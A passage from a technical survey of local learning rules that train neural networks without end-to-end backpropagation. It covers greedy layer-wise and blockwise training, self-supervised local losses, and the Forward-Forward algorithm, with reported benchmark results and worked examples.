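Sequential training finishes one layer, freezes it and then trains the next, as in the pretraining stacks of 2006. Simultaneous training updates every layer as each batch passes through the network, so a layer's inputs keep changing while the layers below it learn. In their 2020 paper on decoupled greedy learning, Belilovsky and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 both ways, with 50 epochs for all the layers together or 50 epochs for each layer in turn. Simultaneous training soon caught up with sequential training and sometimes gave better test accuracy. They also proved that simultaneous training converges, assuming the outputs of the layer below settle quickly enough.

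### The first results on ImageNet

Supervised layer-wise training dates back to at least 1965, but for decades researchers used it only on small problems or to initialize networks for backpropagation. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019) trained convolutional networks layer by layer and never fine-tuned the whole network.

They varied the depth of the auxiliary problem, which counts the layer being trained and any hidden layers in its head. In a one-layer problem, the head only averages the activations over parts of the image and computes weighted sums. A two-layer problem adds one convolutional layer to the head, and a three-layer problem adds two.

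| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | one-layer problems | 58.1 |
| 8 layers | two-layer problems | 65.7 |
| 8 layers | three-layer problems | 69.7 |
| VGG-11 | three-layer problems | 67.6 |
| VGG-11 | backpropagation | 67.9 |

Even training on one-layer problems beat AlexNet's 56.5%. The eight-layer networks also differed in width and normalization, so problem depth may not explain all of the improvement. VGG-11 gives the fairest comparison with backpropagation, where the gap was only 0.3 points. However, each layer trained for 45 epochs, as many as the entire network did with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a five-layer network trained on one-layer problems reached 88.3%, compared with 89.7% for the same design trained with backpropagation. Backpropagation used five times as much memory.

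Belilovsky and colleagues also proved that adding a layer need not make the training loss worse:

training loss with layer l ≤ training loss with layer l − 1

Rectified activations are never negative, so a new layer of the same size can copy its input exactly and reuse the old head, which gives the same loss as before. Training can start from there and keep the best weights it finds. This argument doesn't apply to layers that reduce the image's resolution, and it doesn't show how much each layer helps or whether the final loss will be as low as with joint training. In practice, with one-layer problems, the correct category was among the five best guesses for about 23% of images after the first layer and about 80% after the eighth.

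In 2020, Belilovsky and colleagues switched to training all the layers simultaneously, with heads that needed much less computation. They also tried dividing networks into blocks of several layers, with one head per block.

| Network | Separately trained parts | Local accuracy (%) | Backprop accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 10 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| VGG-13 | 4 | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| VGG-19 | 4 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
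| VGG-19 | 2 | 70.8 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 2 | 74.5 | 74.4 |

These results come from a shortened training schedule. The 2019 paper lists 78.3% for a normally trained ResNet-152, so the table doesn't show that local training would keep up over a full run. (A variant with a buffer between layers also let them work at different speeds.)

### Matching similarities

Nøkland and Eidnes (2019), in *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, gave each layer two heads. One was an ordinary classifier with a prediction loss. The other had a similarity-matching loss, which compares pairs of examples in a batch:

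L_sim = ‖S(g(H)) − S(Y)‖²

Here H holds the layer's activations for the batch, g is a small trained layer, and Y holds the labels, each written as a list with 1 for the correct category and 0 elsewhere. S subtracts each list's average from its entries and then computes the cosine between every pair of lists. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the cosines for g(H) and those for Y.

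With ten categories, the target cosine is 1 for two pictures with the same label and −1/9 for two with different labels. Suppose the activations for two dog pictures have a cosine of 0.4, and those for a dog picture and a cat picture have a cosine of 0.3. The squared differences from the targets are (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 and (0.3 + 0.11)² ≈ 0.17. Reducing these differences makes the activations for the two dogs more alike and those for the dog and the cat less alike.

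The combined loss was 1% prediction loss and 99% similarity loss. The table shows test error on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Network | Backprop | Prediction loss | Similarity loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 33.6 | 32.3 | 33.5 | 30.9 |
| VGG8B | 5.99 | 8.40 | 7.16 | 5.58 |
| VGG11B | 5.56 | 8.39 | 6.70 | 5.30 |
| VGG11B, three times as many filters | 5.02 | 7.37 | 9.34 | 3.97 |

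With both losses, local training beat backpropagation on every network in the table. But Nøkland and Eidnes chose the designs and settings to suit the combined loss and ran each experiment only once. Backpropagation generally reached a lower training error, so the local losses probably helped by reducing overfitting, which matters less on large datasets such as ImageNet, where Nøkland and Eidnes had no results. The method also worked better on ResNets after they removed the residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and are standard in modern networks.

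### Why early layers lose information

Splitting a network into more parts usually increases its error. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, divided a 32-layer ResNet into equal modules, each with a linear head. On CIFAR-10, the error rose from 7.4% with backpropagation to 10.3% with two modules and 24.6% with sixteen.

To find out why, they trained a new linear classifier on each layer's activations. In the locally trained networks, the first module's activations were much easier to classify than those at the same depth in the ordinary network. Later modules hardly improved on them, while the ordinary network improved steadily from layer to layer and overtook the locally trained ones.

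They also estimated how much information the activations contained, using a decoder to reconstruct the image from them and a new convolutional network to predict the label. With backpropagation, information about the image fell gradually through the layers, but information about the label stayed constant. With local training, both fell sharply in the first few modules.

A small example shows how a good local loss can cause this. Suppose each image has three yes-or-no features. The label is "yes" exactly when the first two features agree, and the third feature matches the label 80% of the time. The first layer can pass on only two features. A linear head can't test whether two features agree, so it gets at most 75% right using the first two, but 80% using the third. The layer therefore learns to keep the third feature and drop at least one of the others. A later layer could have labeled every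 image correctly by comparing the first two features, but it no longer receives both.

Preserving information may close only part of the gap between layer-wise and joint training. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a proof by Allen-Zhu and Li that layer-wise training can't match joint training for certain classes of functions. In their account, the lower layers learn slightly wrong features, and only training them together with the higher layers corrects the errors. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) compares several local losses, including similarity matching, and connects the advantage of joint training to layers taking on different roles.

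### Remedies and their costs

Wang and colleagues made each module preserve more of its input by adding a reconstruction term:

loss = λ₁ × reconstruction error + λ₂ × classification loss

A small decoder computes the first term by reconstructing the original image from the module's output. Early modules did better with a small λ₂, which makes them less likely to discard information that doesn't immediately help classification. The table compares the test error (%) of this method with that of deeper heads alone on the same 32-layer network.

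| Training | 2 modules | 4 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear heads | 10.3 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 24.6 |
| Deeper heads | 8.7 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 16.2 |
| Deeper heads and reconstruction | 8.1 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 14.2 |

The best version, which used a loss that compares examples with one another, reduced the error for sixteen modules to 12.8%, still well above backpropagation's 7.4%. The improvement from the reconstruction term supports the information-loss diagnosis, but the remaining gap suggests that information loss is not the only problem.

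The reconstruction term requires extra networks and two more settings to tune. Compared with backpropagation, training a 110-layer ResNet in four modules with this term cut memory from 9.4 to 3.5 gigabytes, took 13% longer, and raised the error from 6.5% to 6.9%. Checkpointing, which recomputes activations instead of storing them, needed 3.9 gigabytes and 28% more time but left the error unchanged. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues split a ResNet-152 into only two modules. Its error was 21.5%, compared with 21.6% for backpropagation, and training used 41% less memory and took 9% longer.

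Deeper heads reduce the pressure on each layer to make its activations linearly separable immediately. In the example with three features, a head with a hidden layer could compare the first two, so keeping both could lower the layer's loss. In 2019 experiments by Belilovsky and colleagues, training with deeper heads made activations less linearly separable in early layers but more so by the end of the network.

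The amount of extra computation depends on the head's design. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, convolutional heads gave 92.2% accuracy but needed as much computation as the convolutional helpers for synthetic gradients. Heads that first reduced the resolution needed 4% of the largest layer's computation and gave 91.2% accuracy.

Another remedy is to let neighbouring blocks overlap. A layer that belongs to two blocks also receives a gradient from the upper one, so its updates partly account for the layers that follow. According to *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026), a method called LoCo did this and came close to backpropagation in training without labels. Overlap requires extra computation for the shared layers and brings back some of the waiting for gradients from later layers.

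The simplest remedy is to use larger blocks. A larger block can extract more complicated features before it has to predict the label, but it also has to store more activations, and its lower layers have to wait for its upper ones. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* describes SEDONA, a method that searches over both the heads and the points where the network is cut into blocks. The choice of cutting points turned out to matter more than the choice of heads.

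### Newer local losses

Some recent methods save computation by not training the heads. *LLS* (Apolinario, Roy and Roy) replaces each head with fixed repeating patterns, one per category. To score a category, the program multiplies the layer's activations by that category's pattern and adds up the results.

Suppose four units have activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The pattern for dogs is +1, +1, −1, −1, and the pattern for cats is +1, −1, +1, −1. The score for dogs is then 3 + 2 − 1 − 0 = 4 and the score for cats is 3 − 2 + 1 − 0 = 2, which gives dogs a probability of 88%. If the picture shows a cat, the errors are +0.88 for dogs and −0.88 for cats. Multiplying each pattern by its error and adding the results gives the four units gradients of 0, 1.76, −1.76 and 0, so the second unit should become less active and the third more active.

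Fixed patterns work less well when there are many categories, because they can't capture similarities between categories. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, an eight-layer network reached 36.0% accuracy with fixed patterns, compared with 61.1% with backpropagation and 54.0% with trained linear heads. Learning how to combine the patterns raised accuracy to 51.4%. Apolinario and colleagues report up to 300 times fewer operations than backpropagation, but that figure counts only the operations that produce each layer's error signal. The forward pass and the weight gradients take as much work as before. Memory use fell by about half.

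*Stochastic Variational Propagation* (Yin and Corradi, 2025) used a fixed random matrix to compress each layer's activations before classifying them. A second term in the loss keeps the similarities between examples consistent from one layer to the next. The method reached 91.4% accuracy with VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.6% for backpropagation, but only 42.5% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 60.8%.

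On ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 72.4% accuracy when divided into three blocks and 59.6% when divided into twelve, compared with 79.4% for backpropagation. Memory use fell from 20.7 gigabytes with backpropagation to 6.5 with three blocks and 4.3 with twelve. A later version, *Stochastic Layer-wise Learning*, uses a different consistency term and, according to its abstract, matches backpropagation on datasets up to ImageNet, where the earlier version fell 7 to 20 points short.

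### Blocks that remove noise

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Training one step doesn't require running the others, because adding noise to a real example produces a suitable input. Two methods from 2025 use this to train the blocks of a network separately.

*NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025) trains each block to predict the clean label from the original image and a noisy version of the label. When the network classifies a new image, the first block starts from pure noise and each block passes a slightly better guess to the next. During training no block needs another block's output, so forward locking disappears as well.

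With ten blocks, NoProp reached 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and 46.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.6% and 47.8% when backpropagation trained a very similar network. These are low scores for both datasets, partly because Li and colleagues didn't add altered copies of the training images. They acknowledge that the network doesn't learn intermediate representations in the usual sense, because the designer fixes in advance what passes between blocks. Since each block sees the original image, an early block can't discard information that a later one needs, but each block has to analyse the image from scratch.

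Shing, Koyama and Akiba (2025), in *DiffusionBlocks*, applied a similar idea to transformers. Each block handles one range of noise levels and learns to recover the clean target from

noisy target = target + (noise level × random noise)

When the network runs, a block moves the noisy target part of the way towards its prediction. If the noise level has to fall from 4 to 1, the block covers three-quarters of the distance, so with a prediction of 2 it moves a noisy value of 6 to 6 − ¾ × (6 − 2) = 3. This resembles a residual connection, which also adds a correction to a block's input, so an existing transformer needs few changes.

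A 12-layer vision transformer split into three blocks reached 59.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.3% for backpropagation. Shing and colleagues also trained a 24-layer diffusion model to generate ImageNet images and measured their quality with FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better). FID was 12.1 with backpropagation, 9.9 with two blocks, 11.1 with three and 14.4 with six. An ordinary diffusion model already trains on one noise level at a time, so dividing it mainly gives each range of noise its own smaller network. The image-generation results are therefore weaker evidence about credit assignment across layers than the classification result.

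They also trained 12-layer language models in four blocks. On a collection of web text, the models scored 0.82 for similarity to human writing, against 0.85 for backpropagation. On another collection, they scored 0.71 against 0.50. Ordinary perplexity is hard to compute for this method, so the results can't be compared directly with the language-model losses of other local rules. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* notes that researchers have studied greedy blocks mainly on image classification. One exception, LoPT (2026), uses local learning in post-training, the stage that adapts an already trained language model.

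### Backpropagation inside the blocks

Most of these methods still use backpropagation over a shorter distance. Belilovsky and colleagues used it to solve each layer's auxiliary problem, so even a single layer received its error through the trained weights of its head. A ResNet-152 split into two parts still passes errors down through about 76 layers in each part. The ImageNet results that match end-to-end backpropagation on very deep networks all come from networks split into only two parts.

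Nøkland and Eidnes needed only one step of backpropagation per layer, from the head to the layer below it. They tried to remove this step by applying the similarity loss directly to simple statistics of the activations, sending the classifier's error back through fixed random weights, and replacing each label with a random code. VGG8B's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.6% to 9.0%, or to 7.8% with twice as many filters.

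## Self-supervised layers and the Forward-Forward algorithm

A layer trained on labels tends to discard information that its own head can't use yet, even if later layers need it. Self-supervised losses may suit hidden layers better. They replace the labels with a task built from the data itself, such as recognising which two patches come from the same picture. A layer can only do this well if it keeps a lot of information about its input.

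### Greedy InfoMax

Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, split a 50-layer ResNet into three modules, blocked all gradients between them, and gave each module the same self-supervised loss. They divided every picture into a grid of overlapping patches. Given its activations z for one patch, a module had to pick out a patch from further down the same picture among patches drawn at random from the batch. It scored each candidate's activations z′ with a trained matrix W:

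score = z′ᵀWz

loss = −log(e^(score of the true patch) / sum of e^(score) over all candidates)

If the true patch scores 2 and two wrong ones score 0, the fraction is 7.39/9.39 = 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Training favours keeping information about the object and the lighting because it helps a module recognise neighbouring patches, but the module can drop random noise in one patch, which doesn't help. Löwe and colleagues call the method Greedy InfoMax because this loss sets a lower bound on the information that a module's output shares with its input.

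The researchers tested the network by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its activations. On STL-10, a mostly unlabelled set of photographs, accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 80.5% for an end-to-end network with a similar loss. The end-to-end result varied by about three points between runs, so the two were roughly equal. When the network was trained with labels, splitting it lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 65.2%.

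The contrast was weaker for speech. Greedy InfoMax identified which sound a speaker was making with 62.5% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for its end-to-end counterpart. With supervised training, the layer-wise version reached 73.4% and the end-to-end version 77.7%. For this task, Greedy InfoMax also relied on a recurrent module trained by backpropagating errors through time, and its accuracy fell to 55.5% without that backpropagation.

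Training the three modules together took 7.0 gigabytes of memory, only slightly less than the 7.7 gigabytes for end-to-end training. Training them one at a time took 2.5 gigabytes for the first module but lowered accuracy on STL-10 to 79.8%. The later modules overfitted more when trained separately, possibly because their inputs no longer changed during training.

### ImageNet in four blocks

Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, tried a similar approach on ImageNet. They used the Barlow Twins loss, which needs no wrong candidates. The program makes two distorted copies of every image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It then computes the correlation Cᵢⱼ, across the batch, between feature i of the first copy and feature j of the second:

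loss = Σ(1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ² (the second sum covers only pairs with i ≠ j)

Suppose two features have self-correlations of 0.9 and 0.8, both cross-correlations are 0.5, and λ is 0.1. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.10. The first sum favours features that survive the distortions. The second sum penalises duplicates, so a block can't reach a low loss by repeating one reliable feature.

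Siddiqui and colleagues split a ResNet-50 into four blocks and trained them simultaneously. A linear classifier on the last block reached 70.48% accuracy, compared with 71.57% for end-to-end training, and two other self-supervised losses gave similarly small gaps. That is a good result for four blocks, since the very deep supervised networks that matched backpropagation on ImageNet had only two. But each block still used ordinary backpropagation across 9 to 18 layers, and the researchers note that using too many blocks reduces accuracy. The block-wise network was also less robust to corrupted images.

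Training the blocks one after another did not work as well. Training the early blocks on labels made their own features better for classification but made the finished network worse, which fits the explanation that supervised layers lose information.

Each block fed its own head, a three-layer helper network with 8,192 units per layer. Each head had about 150 million weights, compared with roughly 25 million in the ResNet-50. Block-wise training needs four of these heads, while end-to-end training needs only one.

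### When a local update equals the global one

Both of these methods still backpropagate inside a module. CLAPP, from *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions* (2020), gives every single layer its own loss. Let z be a layer's activations for one image and c its activations for a distorted copy of the same image or for a different image. The layer's score is zᵀBc, where B is a trained matrix, and its loss is

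max(0, 1 − score) if the images match

max(0, 1 + score) if they don't

The resulting change to the weight from input i to unit j is

Δwⱼᵢ = η γ (Bc)ⱼ σ′(zⱼ) xᵢ

where x is the layer's input and σ′(zⱼ) is the slope of unit j's nonlinear function. The factor γ is +1 for a match, −1 for a mismatch, and 0 if the score is already good enough. No transposed weights appear in this rule, and nothing arrives from the layers above.

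Zihan, Delrocq and colleagues (2026), in *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?*, worked out when such a rule makes exactly the same update as backpropagation from a single loss at the top. Changing the sign of the upper layer's weights doesn't change the right update to the layer below, because the loss compares two sets of activations that both pass through the upper layer, so the change of sign occurs twice and cancels. In the two-weight network, the right change to the first weight did depend on the sign of the second, because the target was fixed.

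For example, suppose the hidden activation is 0.5 for one copy of an image and 0.4 for the other, with B = 1. The hidden score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and its slope with respect to the first activation is 0.4. If the second weight is −1, the top score is (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 0.2. The slope passed back to the hidden layer is (−1) × (−0.4) = 0.4, the same as the slope of the hidden score.

In larger networks, the two updates are identical under these conditions:

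- The network has no nonlinear functions.
- Every weight matrix is square and orthonormal, which means that it can only rotate or reflect its input.
- Each layer's B is unrestricted and already at its best value for the current weights. (Alternatively, B can be fixed so that it has no effect.)

The loss must also be convex, with a penalty on the size of B. To see why this works, write M for the product of all the weight matrices above a layer. The score at the top is

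(Mz)ᵀB_top(Mc) = zᵀ(MᵀB_top M)c

A layer whose own matrix equals MᵀB_top M therefore has the same score as the top layer, and so the same loss and gradient. Because M only rotates or reflects, this matrix is the same size as B_top, so the penalties are equal too. The matrix must therefore be optimal for the layer, which can find it by minimising its own loss, without access to M.

The theorem covers a case in which depth is useless. A stack of rotations can't compute anything a single layer couldn't, as Zihan and colleagues acknowledge, so there is little credit to assign. In a six-layer test network that met the conditions, the local and global updates matched exactly. Dropping any one condition made the updates less alike, especially in the early layers. Zihan and colleagues also could not extend the theorem to networks that normalize activations between layers.

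Guided by the theory, they made two changes to CLAPP for convolutional networks. They gave different regions of the image their own B, because backpropagated errors also differ between regions. They also took c from the last layer instead of the layer being trained, which is better, according to the theory, when layers get smaller towards the top. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
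|---|---|---|---|
| Backprop, same loss | 80.5 | 80.4 | 37.6 |
| Backprop, InfoNCE loss | 80.7 | 82.0 | 36.8 |
| Local, one B for the whole image | 73.2 | 75.1 | 28.2 |
| Local, B varies by region | 80.5 | 78.7 | 36.6 |
| The same, with c from the last layer | 80.7 | 79.4 | 36.7 |
| Local, both kinds of c | 81.2 | 79.6 | 37.8 |

Greedy InfoMax uses an InfoNCE loss. Most of the improvement came from letting B vary by region. The best local version matched backpropagation on two datasets and fell slightly short on STL-10, even though its updates in the early layers still differed considerably from the true gradient.

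Each layer is updated separately and without labels, so the result is stronger evidence for local learning than the block-wise results on ImageNet, although the task was much easier. The backpropagation baselines used a small VGG-style network and linear heads, and Zihan and colleagues expect a ResNet with better heads to outperform them. Taking c from the last layer also brings back update locking, because no layer can update until the whole network has processed the other image.

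### Wider layers

If a narrow layer has to discard information, a wider one might keep it. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* tested this with the Barlow Twins loss on two plain convolutional networks. The four-layer network had 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels (separate feature maps), and the eight-layer network had two layers of each size. The researchers multiplied these channel counts by factors from 0.25 to 16 in the eight-layer network and from 0.25 to 32 in the four-layer network.

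End-to-end training ran for 1,000 epochs. Greedy training divided the 1,000 epochs equally among the layers and froze each layer before training the next. To measure accuracy on CIFAR-10, the program classified each test image by a vote among the 200 training images with the nearest features. The table shows the four-layer results. The weight counts are calculated from the channel numbers.

| Width | Weights (millions) | End-to-end accuracy (%) | Greedy accuracy (%) |
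|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.4 | 67.7 | 63.6 |
| 2× | 1.6 | 72.1 | 67.7 |
| 4× | 6.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| 8× | 25 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| 16× | 99 | 77.8 | 77.0 |
| 32× | 396 | 75.4 | 78.3 |

Greedy training overtook end-to-end training at the greatest width in all three runs, partly because the end-to-end network got worse late in training. In one run it peaked at 77.4% after 260 epochs and ended at 75.4%. Gradually lowering the learning rate raised the final figure to 77.1%, still below the greedy result. The researchers had tuned the settings for end-to-end training, so the comparison did not favour the greedy method.

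However, matching end-to-end accuracy by widening the greedy network took about four times as many weights. At widths from 2× to 16×, each greedy network did about as well as an end-to-end network half as wide, which has a quarter of the weights. The finished greedy network therefore also takes about four times as much computation to run.

The study gives no running times, so the amount of computation needed for training is less clear. Greedy training runs the frozen layers forward only and trains each of the four layers for 250 epochs. If all four layers take equal work and the heads are left out, this comes to about a third of the arithmetic of end-to-end training at the same width. A greedy network twice as wide would then need about 1.3 times the training arithmetic of its end-to-end equivalent.

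Width had an even larger effect on the eight-layer network. Increasing it from 1× to 16× raised greedy accuracy by 12 points and end-to-end accuracy by only 0.1 points, which made the two almost equal. On CIFAR-100, the widest greedy network was again more accurate than its end-to-end equivalent. With SimCLR, another self-supervised loss, end-to-end training remained slightly more accurate at every width.

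Even at 32×, the network trained end-to-end with backpropagation had the lower Barlow Twins training loss, but a lower loss no longer meant better classification. The greedy networks' advantage may therefore depend on this mismatch, and it might not carry over to tasks where the training loss itself matters, such as predicting text. The study didn't test residual connections, supervised learning or networks deeper than eight layers.

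### The Forward-Forward algorithm

Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) is the best-known recent local rule. It replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on positive data and one on negative data. Every layer learns to respond strongly to the positive data and weakly to the negative data. Restricted Boltzmann machines also learn by contrasting two sets of data, but they generate the second set themselves.

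In the supervised version, the program writes the label into the image, in a corner that *Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward* (2023) describes as containing no other information. For handwritten digits, ten pixels are enough, one for each digit, and only the chosen digit's pixel is on. An image of a 7 labelled "7" is positive, and the same image labelled "4" is negative. Only the label differs, so a layer must relate the label to the picture to tell the two apart. In the unsupervised version, the negative examples are altered images, such as mixtures of two pictures.

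A layer's goodness is the sum of its squared activations:

G = Σ aⱼ²

The layer treats an input as positive with probability s(G − θ), where s is the logistic function and θ is a threshold. *The Trifecta* (2023) writes out the loss:

log(1 + e^(θ − G)) for positive data

log(1 + e^(G − θ)) for negative data

Suppose a layer has activations of 2, 1 and 0, and the threshold is 3. Its goodness is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, so the probability of "positive" is s(5 − 3) = 0.88. If the input is positive, the loss is 0.13 and the gradient for the three activations is (−0.48, −0.24, 0), so gradient descent raises the first two slightly. If the input is negative, the loss is 2.13 and the gradient is (3.52, 1.76, 0), so gradient descent lowers both sharply. The program multiplies these gradients by the layer's inputs to get the weight changes, so no error has to travel backward through any weights, including those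 of a small head.

*Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the algorithm normalizes the length of a layer's activations before passing them up, so that the next layer has something to learn. Otherwise, the second layer could just pass on the first layer's activations, which would already be large for positive data and small for negative data. For example, dividing (2, 1, 0) by its length, √5, gives (0.89, 0.45, 0). Activations of (4, 2, 0) would have a goodness of 20 but give the same result. The next layer receives only the relative sizes of the activations and has to learn to tell positive from negative data using those.

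To classify a new image, the program tries every label, adds up the goodness across layers for each one, and picks the label with the highest total, as *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes. This takes ten forward passes for ten digits and would take 1,000 for ImageNet. A linear classifier trained on the activations needs only one pass, but *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) found that it often did slightly worse. In that study's supervised test, Forward-Forward reached 98.03% accuracy and backpropagation 98.77%. The gap was larger on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10.

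### Why Forward-Forward lags

*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) trained ResNets with 18 to 56 layers on CIFAR-10. Backpropagation reached 95% to 96% accuracy, and methods that give each layer a classification loss were 5 to 8 points lower. Methods based on goodness reached only 31% to 42%. The differences were also large for language models, measured by perplexity.

| Weights (millions) | Backprop | Classification loss at each layer | Forward-Forward |
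|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 30 | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 124 | 28 | 42 | 258 |

The ratio of Forward-Forward's perplexity to backpropagation's grew from 3.7 to 9.2. Forward-Forward had almost stopped improving, with a perplexity of 256 at 51 million weights and 258 at 124 million.

Wu and colleagues give two explanations. One is that when a layer changes, it also changes the inputs of the next layer, whose own update assumed the old inputs. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the average loss falls quickly until it is within some distance of its minimum. That distance is only an upper limit on the remaining error, so the proof doesn't show that training gets stuck. In a small test model, however, the loss did level off, at a value that depended on the number of layers.

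The other explanation is that the layers' learning signals have too little variety. The goodness gradient is always a multiple of the layer's activations, like the two multiples of (2, 1, 0) in the example. If two images have nearly the same activations at some layer, they produce nearly the same correction or its opposite, regardless of what would help the later layers. Backpropagation can produce quite different corrections for the two images, because its errors come from the output.

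Wu and colleagues proved that activations for different inputs can become more alike with every layer until they are almost indistinguishable. The proof assumes independent random weights, which trained layers don't have, so the experiments matter more. They divided a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks, trained each block with backpropagation on its own goodness loss, and varied the number of layers per block. They also measured the effective rank of the error signals, which is roughly the number of independent directions they span.

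| Blocks × layers per block | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 53.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 × 2 | 58.1 | 5.1 |
| 4 × 3 | 67.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 × 4 | 72.2 | 5.1 |
| 2 × 6 | 76.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 × 12 | 78.7 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backprop | 85.7 | 31.7 |

In the row with one block of 12 layers, the network uses backpropagation throughout but keeps the goodness objective. Comparing this row with the others shows that about 26 points of the 33-point gap come from cutting the gradient path between layers, and the other seven come from using goodness instead of a normal classification loss.

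In another test, the researchers made all the directions in each weight update equally strong, much as Muon does. In a three-layer network, this raised Forward-Forward from 47.4% to 57.7% and backpropagation from 77.6% to 79.0%. Low variety in the updates therefore seems to be part of the problem, but Forward-Forward still trailed backpropagation by 21 points.

Newer variants do much better than the original. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, lists CIFAR-10 results that rise from about 59% for Hinton's version to 78% in 2024 and over 91% in 2026. Chen's own variant, DTG-FF, reached 91.3% in its main version, compared with 93.7% for the same network trained by backpropagation with a loss at every layer. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 67.3% and 73.2%. (Chen picked the best test result during training for both methods, so all four are a little optimistic.)

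These variants have also moved away from the original idea. For images, DTG-FF doesn't use negative data. Each layer measures goodness in different parts of the image, converts the measurements into category scores with a fixed random matrix, and trains on an ordinary classification loss. This makes it very similar to the supervised layer-wise methods with fixed heads. Chen suggests that several of the improvements partly compensate for the missing supervised signal that backpropagation would carry between layers, though no experiment has isolated their effects.

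The gap seems to grow with the number of categories. Each picture in CIFAR-100 has one label from 100 narrow categories and another from 20 broad ones. After 50 epochs, DTG-FF was 11.4 points behind backpropagation on the narrow categories and 8.0 points behind on the broad ones. Neither method had finished training by then, so the exact difference is uncertain.

Tests on artificial data suggested the opposite. When a small random network supplied the labels, DTG-FF went from 0.2 points behind backpropagation with five categories to 2.0 points ahead with 50. Adding categories to an artificial task gives the network more outputs, but not necessarily categories as hard to tell apart as two breeds of dog. Chen therefore warns against using such tests to predict how local rules will perform on real images.

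On larger images from 100 ImageNet categories, DTG-FF reached 49.4%. Chen compares this with 75.6% for a ResNet-50, a stronger network, trained by backpropagation without labels. Another recent Forward-Forward variant, BiCovG, reached 73.0% on the same categories with a 16-layer VGG. On all 1,000 categories, the variant ASGE reached 51.6% with an 18-layer ResNet four times as wide as usual, while backpropagation reaches about 70% at the usual width.

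### Memory on an 8-gigabyte machine

Chen also measured how much memory Forward-Forward saves by discarding each layer's activations as soon as that layer has updated. With small images and batches of 256, DTG-FF used 1.54 gigabytes and processed 1,726 images a second, while backpropagation used 1.59 gigabytes and processed 1,586.

The harder test used full-size images, an 11-layer VGG and a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Each method updated its weights after every 128 images.

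| Method | Peak memory (GB) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain backprop | 8.18 | 14 |
| Backprop with checkpointing | 6.35 | 92 |
| Backprop, two batches of 64 | 4.18 | 157 |
| Backprop, four batches of 32 | 2.19 | 157 |
| DTG-FF | 7.90 | 138 |

Plain backpropagation was slow because it ran out of GPU memory and spilled into the computer's main memory. The next two rows after checkpointing show results with gradient accumulation, a standard remedy. The program processes 64 images, keeps their gradient, processes another 64, adds the two gradients, and then updates the weights, so it never stores activations for more than 64 images at once. With this technique, backpropagation needed 47% less memory than DTG-FF and ran 14% faster.

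The comparison isn't quite even, because a local method could also accumulate gradients over smaller batches. With all 128 images processed at once, DTG-FF used 3% less memory than plain backpropagation, a far smaller saving than backpropagation gained from splitting the batch.

One likely reason is that the largest layer sets the minimum memory use. The first layer, as in VGG-13, produces about 3.2 million activations per image. At four bytes each, a single copy for 128 images takes 1.6 gigabytes, even if the program stores only one layer at a time. Discarding activations early should save more in networks with many layers of similar size, which Chen did not test.

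## Training with forward passes only

The Forward-Forward algorithm uses neither a backward pass nor an output loss. Perturbation methods keep the output loss and find out by trial how to lower it. The program adds a little random noise to the network, runs it forward and measures how much the loss changes. It then moves the weights in the direction of the noise if the loss fell, and in the opposite direction if it rose. In *How to Guess a Gradient*, Singhal, Cheung and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to work by Polyak and by Spall in 1987.

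### Estimating a gradient from noise

Write g for the gradient and v for a list of random numbers, one per weight. When the weights move along v, the loss changes at the rate g·v, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = (g·v)v

The program doesn't need to know g, because it can measure g·v with two forward passes, one of them with a small amount ε of the noise added:

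g·v ≈ [loss(w + εv) − loss(w)] / ε

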